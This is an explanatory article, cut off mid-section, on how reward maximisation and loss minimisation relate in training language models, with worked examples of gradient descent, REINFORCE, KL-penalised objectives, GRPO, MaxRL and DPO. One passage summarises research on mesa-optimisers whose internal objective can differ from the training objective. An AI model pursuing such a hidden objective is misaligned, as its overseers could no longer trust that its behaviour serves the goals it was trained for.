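# Reward maximisation, loss minimisation and whether learned optimisation is intelligence

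## Objectives, training and the three claims at issue

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires an ability from data or trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Nearly all of it works by optimisation. Engineers choose a single number, the objective, and a training procedure adjusts the program to lower or raise that number. An objective to be lowered is called a loss, and it usually measures error against given data. An objective to be raised is usually a reward, which is a score for what the program does.

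Reward maximisation and loss minimisation look like mirror images. Charpentier, Élie and Remlinger (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance*, write that both are the same problem as minimising regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. This equivalence can lead to the broader argument that neither objective has anything to do with understanding or intelligence, because training only changes a number. That argument combines several claims, some about the number, some about the procedure that changes it and some about the finished program, so it helps to look first at what training does.

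### Parameters and gradient descent

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a language model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, but one parameter is enough to show how training works.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a bag of apples as θ times its weight in kilograms, and the only data point is a 2 kg bag that sold for 6 francs. Take the squared error as the loss:

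$$L(\theta) = (6 - 2\theta)^2$$

At θ = 1 the model predicts 2 francs and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −4(6 − 2θ) = −16, and the minus sign means that raising θ a little will lower the loss. Gradient descent takes a step against the slope:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \times \text{slope}$$

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With α = 0.05, θ moves from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes θ to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps approach θ = 3, where the loss is zero. With α = 0.3, the first step takes θ to 5.8, the loss rises to 31.36, and every later step ends further from θ = 3. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a learning rate that is too small makes training slow and one that is too large makes it overshoot or diverge.

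A model with many parameters has one slope for each. The full list of slopes is called the gradient, and the same rule updates all the parameters at once. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small portion of the data at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent. To maximise an objective, they add the step instead of subtracting it. The rule does not depend on what the model is for, so the same arithmetic can train a model to predict apple prices or to play chess.

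### Learning from given answers

In supervised learning, the data include the right answers, and the loss measures how far the model's output is from them. The most important case for present-day systems is predicting the next word of a text. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow.

Given the text "She poured the tea into a", a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to "cup", 0.3 to "mug", 0.15 to "jug" and a combined 0.05 to all other words. In this example, the next word in the document is "mug". The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual word, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The loss would have been 0.11 if the model had given "mug" a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 if it had given it 0.01. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) calls this loss more or less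 the de facto standard for training neural networks.

A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one per word. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the word's probability, minus 1 if it is the word in the document. That gives −0.7 for "mug", +0.5 for "cup" and +0.15 for "jug". A descent step therefore raises the score for "mug" and lowers the score for "cup" the most, although "cup" would also have made a good sentence, because cross-entropy measures distance from the document rather than quality as such. Over many documents, the increases and decreases balance when the model's probabilities match how often each word actually comes next.

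The choice between minimising and maximising here is only a sign convention. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as maximising the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same training as minimising the negative log-likelihood.

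### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning does without the right answers. The system finds itself in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. What training tries to make large is the expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

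$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

If the only reward is a 1 on the third step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return from the start is 0.81.

A language model fits this scheme fairly easily. In Yang and colleagues' mapping, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. The policy is the model. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, when the whole response receives a single score, and γ is commonly 1.

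A model asked "What is 17 × 24?" might answer 408 one time in four. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward equals the pass rate, 0.25. Training might sample eight answers, two of them correct, and change the parameters to make those two more probable. In the simplest version of the method, the six wrong answers contribute nothing directly to the update and become less probable only because probabilities must sum to one. Many practical versions first subtract an average score, which makes the wrong answers' scores negative, so the update directly lowers their probability.

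Training here is on-policy, meaning that the current model generates the training examples, so they change as the model changes. Charpentier and colleagues contrast learning from given data with active experimentation. In their example, an online shop choosing which products to suggest can show what has sold well so far, or try something less certain and see how it sells. A reward also grades what the system did without showing it anything better. If the model answers a question correctly 1 per cent of the time, a batch of eight samples contains no correct answer about 92 per cent of the time, and the plain method then has nothing to reinforce.

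### How a language model passes through both

That weakness is one reason why developers rarely start with reinforcement learning. They first train by imitation until the model succeeds some of the time. The best-documented recent case is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, whose training Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report stage by stage. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the stages up to and including reinforcement learning were in outline these:

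| Stage | Training material | Objective | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, later also images and audio | Cross-entropy on the next token | 15 trillion tokens, then about 4 trillion more |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests paired with good responses | Cross-entropy on the response | 3.7 million text samples, plus images and speech |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with checkable answers; the model writes the responses | Expected reward | About 349,300 prompts, 480 update steps, roughly a million sampled responses |

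Programs checked the model's output and rewarded mathematical answers that matched the known result, code that passed every test case, and responses that obeyed formal constraints in the instructions. The next stage fitted the model to a judge's preferences between its responses, and a short final stage fitted it to a published charter of values.

Other developers use much the same order. DeepSeek-AI calls supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and distillation (training on another model's probabilities) the "standard paradigm". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the same sequence in the earlier models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and adds that frontier training repeats stages. DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on its own best outputs, and reinforcement learning again.

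The companies with the strongest models disclose far less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement names pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment without giving details. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes pretraining and then "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". Most of what outsiders know about the mix of training methods therefore comes from open models. For one pipeline whose compute is fully accounted for, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts reinforcement learning at about 17 per cent of the total, not counting earlier data generation, and predicts that the share will grow.

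A present-day language model cannot be cleanly classified as either a loss minimiser or a reward maximiser, because both kinds of training shaped the same parameters.

### Three things that "learned optimisation" can mean

The phrase can refer to the training process, the trained model, or a search that the model itself carries out. People arguing about intelligence easily shift from one of these meanings to another.

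*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through parameter values, but a trained model may not. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in very well because a human designer searched for a shape that would, but which runs no search itself. Image classifiers generally don't run one either. A network could, however, learn to predict the results of several plans and choose the best one, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. The criterion it uses to choose may differ from the training objective. High-scoring behaviour alone doesn't show whether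 a network works this way, because that depends on its internal structure.

Once training stops, the objective plays no further part, and the parameters determine how the network responds to its inputs. The online essay *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a simple network trained with reward to choose the left of two levers. If the rewards are switched after training so that only the right lever gives one, the network still chooses left. Although reward shaped its behaviour, the network does nothing to seek reward, and it may take a long time to unlearn the habit even if training resumes.

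"Gradient descent is not intelligent" and "the trained model is not intelligent" are therefore different claims, and neither implies the other. An intelligent designer produced the bottle cap, which has no intelligence. Natural selection, which few people would call intelligent, produced human brains. Hubinger and colleagues warn that their analogy between evolution and training will not survive close scrutiny, but the argument here does not depend on it, because a single case of an unintelligent process producing something intelligent is enough to show that the first claim does not imply the second.

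### The claims and why they come apart

The claim of sameness is that minimising a loss and maximising a reward are one problem in two notations. This is trivially true of any single number, because flipping its sign turns one problem into the other. The more interesting claim is that the training methods themselves coincide, and Song and colleagues defend the strongest recent version. They bring pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under a single likelihood-based algorithm, though only for what they call "suitable" reinforcement-learning objectives. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also finds a common form, in which each stage pulls the model towards a target distribution. The target is a fixed dataset in pretraining and fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards it is the model's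 own correct answers, so it depends on the model being trained.

A separate claim is that an objective specifies what to optimise but does not explain the ability that results. The objective "make correct answers more probable" determines which way training moves the parameters. It does not explain what steps the finished network uses to multiply 17 by 24, or why this training produced those steps rather than a table of memorised products.

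Another question is whether a system produced by optimisation can be intelligent. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, proposed by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, holds that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In reply, *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation fails to explain knowledge, perception, language and much else. Whether such a system is intelligent depends partly on the definition of intelligence, and is a separate question from whether it is conscious.

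Even if reward maximisation and loss minimisation are the same, objectives may still explain what a system does. A soap film across a wire loop settles into the shape with the least area, and a physicist could equally say that it maximises the negative of its area. If the principle of least area explains the shape, it does so in either notation. The sameness also does not settle whether trained systems are intelligent. If the two kinds of training were equivalent in every respect, a conclusion about the products of one would apply to the products of the other, but that conclusion would need separate support.

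Even if the objective does not explain the ability, that also does not show that the ability is not intelligence. To a first approximation, natural selection shaped the human brain for reproductive success. Nobody could work out from that criterion alone how people plan journeys, but people can still plan them.

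## How a reward can be rewritten as a loss, and a loss as a reward

The simplest rewriting changes a sign. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward of a model with parameters θ, then

$$\arg\max_\theta J(\theta)=\arg\min_\theta\,[-J(\theta)]$$

and a gradient step up $J$ changes the parameters in exactly the same way as a gradient step down $-J$. Because this holds for every objective, it doesn't connect reward with cross-entropy in particular. A closer connection would have to show that raising expected reward amounts to raising a log-likelihood. Several such results exist. Some are exact identities, others need strong assumptions, and one is an approximation that is close only when the model already answers most questions correctly.

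### From a loss to a reward

Supervised learning becomes a reward problem if each example is treated as a one-step decision. The input is the state, the model's output is the action, and the reward is minus the loss. The episode then ends, and the next input does not depend on the action. Maximising expected reward is therefore the same as minimising average loss.

The action has to be whatever the loss measures. If the loss counts wrong labels, the action is a label. Cross-entropy depends on probabilities, so the action is the model's whole list of probabilities. In the earlier tea example, the model gave the document's word, "mug", a probability p of 0.3, so the reward for the list is ln p, or −1.20. A different reward problem treats one sampled word as the action and gives it a reward of 1 if it matches the document and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then p, or 0.3. This difference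 between p and ln p recurs in most of the results below.

The conversion also works for decisions with several steps. Dulac-Arnold, Denoyer and colleagues (2011), in *Datum-Wise Classification*, wanted a classifier that looks at few features of an easy input and more features of a hard one, much as a doctor orders more tests for a puzzling patient. Their classifier starts with no information. At each step it either acquires one more feature, for a reward of −λ, or names a category and stops, for a reward of 0 if the category is right and −1 if it is wrong. A run that uses two features and ends correctly earns −2λ in total. Over N training examples,

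$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(\Delta_i+\lambda n_i\right)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_i$$

where Δ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, n is the number of features used, and R is the total reward. The parameters that minimise the left side therefore maximise the average total reward. This is an exact identity, and it had a practical use. The loss on the left is a hard combinatorial problem, but the reward version allowed Dulac-Arnold and colleagues to use a standard reinforcement-learning method, in which the program tries out actions and records the total reward that follows. Each round of that method ends by fitting a linear regression to the recorded rewards, which again minimises a loss.

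Such conversions were a familiar topic by then. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, a 2004 handbook chapter by Barto and Dietterich, lists "problem conversion" in its abstract among the points on which it compares the two fields.

Cross-entropy can also keep the sampled answer as the action, but the reward then has to take an unusual form. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and y* for the answer in the data set. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set out the identity, which with the sign changed for maximisation is

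$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The fraction acts as the reward. It is one divided by the probability of y* if the model samples y*, and zero otherwise. The model samples y* with that same probability, so the two probabilities cancel. For "mug", the reward would be 3.33 at a probability of 0.3 and 100 at a probability of 0.01.

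The identity is exact as long as the model gives y* some probability. Jiang and colleagues infer from it that supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as reinforcement learning. That conclusion is stronger than the algebra supports, because this reward shrinks as the model improves, while in an ordinary reward problem the designer fixes the reward in advance. A fixed reward of 1 for a match has a different gradient. Their survey also describes a method by Wu and colleagues that multiplies each token's loss by the token's predicted probability, which cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves a fixed reward of 1 for each matching token.

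### From a reward to a weighted log-likelihood

The obstacle to the opposite conversion is that a program that marks "408" as correct returns a score with no slope, meaning that the score doesn't show how it would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. The standard solution is REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. The only slope it needs is that of the model's own probabilities.

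For one question, the expected reward is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its reward. Taking the gradient, and then multiplying and dividing by the probability, gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The final fraction is the gradient of the logarithm, so

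$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The trainer samples an answer from the model, computes the gradient that supervised learning would have used if that answer had come from a data set, and multiplies it by the reward. The expected value of this product is exactly the gradient of a loss equal to minus the expected reward, provided that the reward doesn't depend on the model's parameters. An average over a handful of samples is therefore an unbiased estimate of that gradient.

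If the reward in the tea sentence is 1 for "mug" and 0 for every other word, the expected-reward gradient is the log-likelihood gradient multiplied by 0.3, the probability of "mug". With respect to the scores for "mug", "cup" and "jug", the log-likelihood gradient is +0.7, −0.5 and −0.15, and the expected-reward gradient is +0.21, −0.15 and −0.045. Both point in the same direction, so for a single question with a single right answer, the factor only changes the length of the step. When many questions share the same parameters, it also determines how much each question counts.

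The derivation extends to tasks with many steps. The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\!\left[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

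Here R(τ) is the total reward of the sequence τ. Benhamou (2019), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning*, compares this expression with cross-entropy term by term, with the total reward in place of the true label. He limits the analogy to tasks where actions have little or no influence on the environment, and his experiment is a program that trades Facebook shares without moving the price. The formula holds without this limit, but the limit matters because a model's answers in supervised learning do not change the next example, while actions in most reward problems affect what comes next.

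Software usually implements REINFORCE as a loss, −r log π averaged over the sampled answers, and treats the samples and their rewards as constants. At the current parameters this loss has the right gradient, but its value doesn't measure performance. With rewards of 0 and 1, a batch in which every answer is wrong has a loss of zero, the lowest possible value.

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the expected update. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so they cannot all rise together, and the expected gradient of log π is zero. This is why trainers can subtract the batch average from the rewards. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fact to analyse a linear variant of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer the answers in a data set to its own samples. In this variant, the term involving the model's own samples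 amounts to giving them all the same reward, so it averages to zero. The expected update is therefore exactly that of supervised fine-tuning, for any model.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model near the one they started from. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

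It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a target distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each one by exp(r/β), and divides by their sum Z so that the results add up to 1:

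$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π, the model being trained, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence between π and a known target distribution. The objective is largest when this divergence is zero, which happens when π equals the target.

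Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 × e, or about 0.544, for B. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.595 and 0.405, so B becomes more likely than before but remains less likely than A. The probability of B is about 0.9998 with β = 0.1 and about 0.216 with β = 10. Without any penalty, the best policy always chooses B.

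Maximum likelihood also minimises a KL divergence, but with the distributions in the opposite order. If q is the distribution of the data and π is the model, the average cross-entropy loss equals KL(q‖π) plus the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change. KL(q‖π) is called the forward divergence, and it averages over the data. Maximising the penalised reward minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*), which averages over the model's own outputs.

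The order matters only when the model can't match the target perfectly. Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of 0.495 each and a bad answer 0.01, and only two models are available. The broad model gives each answer a probability of one third. The narrow model gives the first good answer 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each.

| Model | Forward: KL(target‖model) | Reverse: KL(model‖target) |
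|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Likelihood training would select the broad model, because the narrow one gives almost no probability to an answer that makes up half the data. Maximising the penalised reward would instead select the narrow model, because a third of the broad model's answers are bad. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that, when β = 1, reinforcement learning with this kind of penalty finds the reverse projection, which is the available policy with the smallest reverse divergence from the target.

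A trainer can also approach the same target from the forward side. The trainer samples 100 answers from the reference model, about 80 of them A and 20 of them B, and weights each one by exp(r/β). At β = 1, the A answers have a total weight of 80 and the B answers about 54.4. Ordinary maximum likelihood on these weighted answers again gives probabilities of 0.595 for A and 0.405 for B. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) places two older methods, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression, in this forward family. The general idea is that the learning step is supervised and the rewards determine what data it uses, which Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) summarise in the title of their blog post, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

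### Reward as evidence

The same formula has a third reading, known as control as inference, which Sergey Levine set out in a tutorial in 2018. Treat the reference model as a prior belief about which answer will appear. Then invent an event called success, and define its probability for each answer as

$$P(\text{success}\mid y)=e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$$

Subtracting the largest reward keeps the probability of success at or below 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer given success, which is the target distribution π*. In the example, A succeeds with probability 0.368 and B with probability 1. Multiplying these by the priors, 0.8 and 0.2, and normalising gives 0.595 and 0.405 again.

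The algebra is exact, but the exponential link between reward and success is a definition that the theorist chooses. It also needs care in environments that involve luck, because plain conditioning on success makes lucky events more probable as well as good actions. If a gambler ended the day rich, a winning lottery ticket may be the most likely explanation, but buying tickets is still a poor policy. Levine's tutorial therefore keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and adjusts only the policy. This problem does not arise when a language model writes text by itself, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text.

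When a checker marks answers right or wrong, the probability of success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so there is no need to choose an exponential to convert rewards into probabilities. Conditioning on success then removes the model's wrong answers and keeps its correct ones in the same relative proportions as before.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and the pass rate

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, expected-reward training maximises the average pass rate p over all questions. Likelihood training would maximise the average of log p. Other methods have objectives that fall between or outside these two, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives a way to compare them.

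Davis and Recht start from a loop common to most of these methods. The trainer samples several answers to a question, has them marked, gives each answer a weight, and takes a supervised step on the weighted answers. Designers usually justify the weights as a way to reduce random variation, but Davis and Recht show that they also determine the objective. If each weight depends only on the answer's own mark and on how many of the other samples were correct, the expected step is exactly the gradient of some function h(p), where p is the model's probability of answering the question correctly.

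For plain REINFORCE, h(p) = p. For a method that discards wrong answers and averages over the correct ones, h approaches log p, plus a constant, as the number of samples grows. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics, subtracts the average reward of the batch and divides by its standard deviation. For finite batches, its h is approximately 2 arcsin √p, and the small constant it uses to avoid division by zero moves h towards p. All three functions increase with the pass rate. Davis and Recht also give a recipe for finding weights that approximate any smooth h.

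Tajwar and colleagues connect expected reward with log-likelihood through a series:

$$\log p=-(1-p)-\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}-\dots$$

The first term of the series is p − 1, the expected reward minus a constant, so expected-reward training optimises a first-order approximation to the log-likelihood. The full series is exact for any pass rate p above zero, but the first term alone is accurate only near p = 1. At p = 0.9, the first term is −0.1 and the true value is −0.105. At p = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the first term is −0.9 and −0.99, while the true values are −2.30 and −4.61.

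In the later terms, (1 − p) to the power k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Log-likelihood therefore also includes the chance of at least one success in two attempts, in three attempts and so on. Small improvements on questions that the model rarely gets right raise these chances sharply.

Training on the log-likelihood turns out to need only a small change to REINFORCE. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and substituting the REINFORCE identity gives

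$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\middle|\;y\text{ is correct}\right]$$

This is an average over correct answers only. Suppose the trainer samples N answers, of which K are correct. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct answers and divides by N, while the method of Tajwar and colleagues, called MaxRL, divides by K. If no answer is correct, MaxRL makes no update, and that happens with probability (1 − p) to the power N. The expected update is therefore

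$$\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

which is exactly the gradient of the series cut off after N terms. With N = 1 this is REINFORCE, and as N grows it approaches maximum likelihood. The version that Tajwar and colleagues use in practice also subtracts a baseline, and it matches the series cut off after N − 1 terms. For REINFORCE, more samples only reduce the noise in the estimate of a fixed objective. For MaxRL they change the objective itself.

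For a single question, the methods differ only in how strongly they push the model. In the earlier case of eight answers, two of them correct, REINFORCE weights each correct answer by 0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25 after subtracting the average reward. GRPO uses 1.73 and −0.58, and MaxRL uses 3 and −1. The ratio of the two weights is the same each time, so all three push the model in the same direction.

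That force decides which questions matter most. Each method's expected step on a question is the gradient of p multiplied by a weight, and the weight depends only on p:

| Pass rate p | Expected reward, 1 | GRPO, 1/√(p(1−p)) | Log-likelihood, 1/p | MaxRL with N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.33 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.33 | 10 | 5.70 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 100 | 7.73 |

GRPO's weight is symmetric around a pass rate of one half, so questions with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same weight. Log-likelihood gives a question with a pass rate of 0.01 a weight 90 times that of one with a pass rate of 0.9. MaxRL's weight cannot exceed the number of samples, so with eight samples it is at most 8 at a pass rate of 0.01, far below the log-likelihood weight of 100.

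The weights alone exaggerate the effect, because the gradient of p is itself small when p is near zero. For a question with one right answer, as in the tea example, p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of the right answer's score. The push on that score is therefore p(1 − p) for expected reward and 1 − p for log-likelihood. Compared with a question where p is 90 per cent, a question where p is 1 per cent gets about a ninth of the push under expected reward and about ten times the push under log-likelihood.

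Tajwar and colleagues agree with Davis and Recht on this algebra but interpret it differently. Tajwar and colleagues treat log-likelihood as the principled objective and reinforcement learning as a workaround, used because nobody can differentiate through sampled text. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better option varies by task. On a single question, every increasing h reaches its maximum at the same point. A model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly would also maximise the objective for every such h.

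Davis and Recht have the stronger argument about the word "likelihood". In statistics, a likelihood is the probability of observed data. If each question has one correct answer, log p is the ordinary log-likelihood of that answer. If thousands of different programs would pass the same tests, log p is the log-probability that the model writes any of them, which is an event the developer wants rather than data somebody observed. The logarithm may still be a good weighting. Experiments have to determine whether it trains better models, and Tajwar and colleagues report that it does.

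The likelihood reading has one further consequence, with a history that goes back to 1997, when Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton linked reward learning to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting models with unobserved parts. Here the observed event is that the answer was correct, and the unobserved part is the text that led to it. Let q be the distribution of the current model's correct answers, and keep it fixed while the parameters change. For any new parameters,

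$$\log p_\theta\;\ge\;\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y)}$$

and the two sides are equal at the current parameters. A change that makes the fixed collection of correct answers more likely raises the right side, so it must raise log p by at least as much. Fitting a model to its own successes, by plain supervised learning, therefore raises the log of the pass rate, as long as the collection represents q well. With only a few samples the guarantee is approximate.

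### Rewards learned from comparisons

For tasks such as summarising an article, no program can mark the answer. Developers instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

so a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a preference of about 73 per cent. Fitting the reward model is ordinary maximum likelihood. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well on the fitted reward.

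The trainer can take a shorter route by using the language model's own log-probability for an answer as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and fitting the language model directly to the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, works this way, with a correction for the reference model. Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the long and short routes produce the same policy.

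The proof has two steps. Suppose the reward models considered are exactly the log-probability functions of the available policies. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly then use the same formula, the same comparisons and the same set of functions, so the fitted reward r equals the log-probabilities of the directly fitted policy. The second step applies reinforcement learning to r, with an entropy bonus of strength 1 in place of a reference model. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r), which is the directly fitted policy itself. For example, if that policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.595 and 0.405, the rewards are the logarithms of those numbers, and reinforcement learning returns the same probabilities.

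The theorem is exact, but it assumes that the two sets of functions coincide, that both optimisations reach their true optimum, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Swamy and colleagues note that this last assumption is not reasonable when the comparisons come from many raters with different tastes. A second theorem shows that the long route matches DPO when training uses a reference model. It also assumes that the network can represent the best of all possible policies. In both theorems, the likelihood is that of the human comparisons, not of a body of text.

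In practice, the long route often does better than the short one, including in Swamy and colleagues' own experiments. This is puzzling because sampling from the model cannot add information about human preferences beyond what the comparisons contain, so the long route should have no advantage. Swamy and colleagues suspect that the explanation lies in the assumption about the sets of functions. For many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a good reward model only needs to recognise paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, while a good policy needs the right direction at every cell. Training may therefore find a simple reward model easily, even when the network could also represent complicated ones.

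A further theorem covers the case where the reward model comes from a restricted set of simple functions. The long route then gives the same policy as maximum likelihood over only those policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This theorem, too, assumes that the language model can represent the ideal policy for the fitted reward exactly, and that the log-probabilities of the restricted maximum-likelihood policy belong to the simple set. On this account, reinforcement learning still maximises likelihood, but over a smaller set of policies.

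### One loss for every stage of training

Song and colleagues build their single training algorithm on MaxRL. It uses one loss for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alike:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac1T\sum_{\text{examples}}\sum_{\ell}w_\ell\,\log\pi_\theta(z_\ell\mid z_{<\ell})$$

Here z is a sequence of tokens, w is a weight for each token, and T is the number of tokens in the batch, not counting prompts. The training stages differ only in where the text comes from and in the weights. In pretraining, every token has a weight of 1. In supervised fine-tuning, prompt tokens have a weight of 0 and response tokens have a weight of 1. In reinforcement learning, tokens in prompts and wrong answers have a weight of 0, and tokens in correct answers have a weight of one divided by the measured pass rate. If two out of eight answers are correct, that weight is 4.

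Plain REINFORCE fits the same scheme but weights each question by its pass rate. Suppose a training set contains two questions in equal numbers, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The expected REINFORCE step is proportional to a maximum-likelihood step on the model's correct answers, with the first question making up 90 per cent of the data and the second 10 per cent. With enough samples, MaxRL would weight the two questions equally. Song and colleagues also cover rewards that take any value between 0 and 1. TailRL, one of the methods they include, counts every answer above a threshold as a success and averages the log-probability of success over all thresholds.

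These identities between expected gradients are exact, but they hold only at the current parameters, because the trainer treats the model's correct answers as a fixed data set during each step. A pretraining loss on a fixed body of text can be compared from week to week, but the loss on generated answers cannot.

The match with the policy gradient also depends on sampling answers from the current model. In Song and colleagues' system, one set of machines generates answers while another updates the model, so the answers come from an older copy. In the batches they inspected, that copy was 12 to 44 updates behind. The training is still maximum likelihood, fitted to the older copy's successes, but its gradient no longer matches, in general, the gradient of the current model's expected reward or pass rate.

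The proof by Song and colleagues covers idealised versions of PPO and GRPO, but it may not cover the versions that developers run. PPO, for years the standard algorithm for training language models on human preferences, limits how far each update can change the probability of an answer, and GRPO does the same. Song and colleagues note that with these limits, KL penalties and averages estimated from small batches, training may no longer have the form of a likelihood fit to a fixed target.

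## Where the rewriting stops

The conversions from reward to likelihood begin after the model has produced some answers and a checker has marked them. The learning step can then be ordinary supervised learning. Barto and Dietterich compare the whole tasks and conclude that, in general, a loss-minimisation task can be converted into a reward-maximisation task, but not the reverse. A supervised learner has to reproduce the output it is given for each input, while a reward learner has to find the action that scores best.

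Their example is a person walking around with a mobile phone in search of good reception. Each reading gives the signal strength at one spot, but not the direction of a better one. The person's regret is the strength at the best spot minus the strength at the current one. Regret is a valid loss, and Charpentier and colleagues use it to equate the two kinds of problem, but the person can't calculate it without knowing the strength at the best spot. When a checker marks answers right or wrong, the best possible score is known to be 1, so a trainer can estimate the regret as one minus the pass rate, though this doesn't show which answer would score 1.

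### Data that depend on the learner

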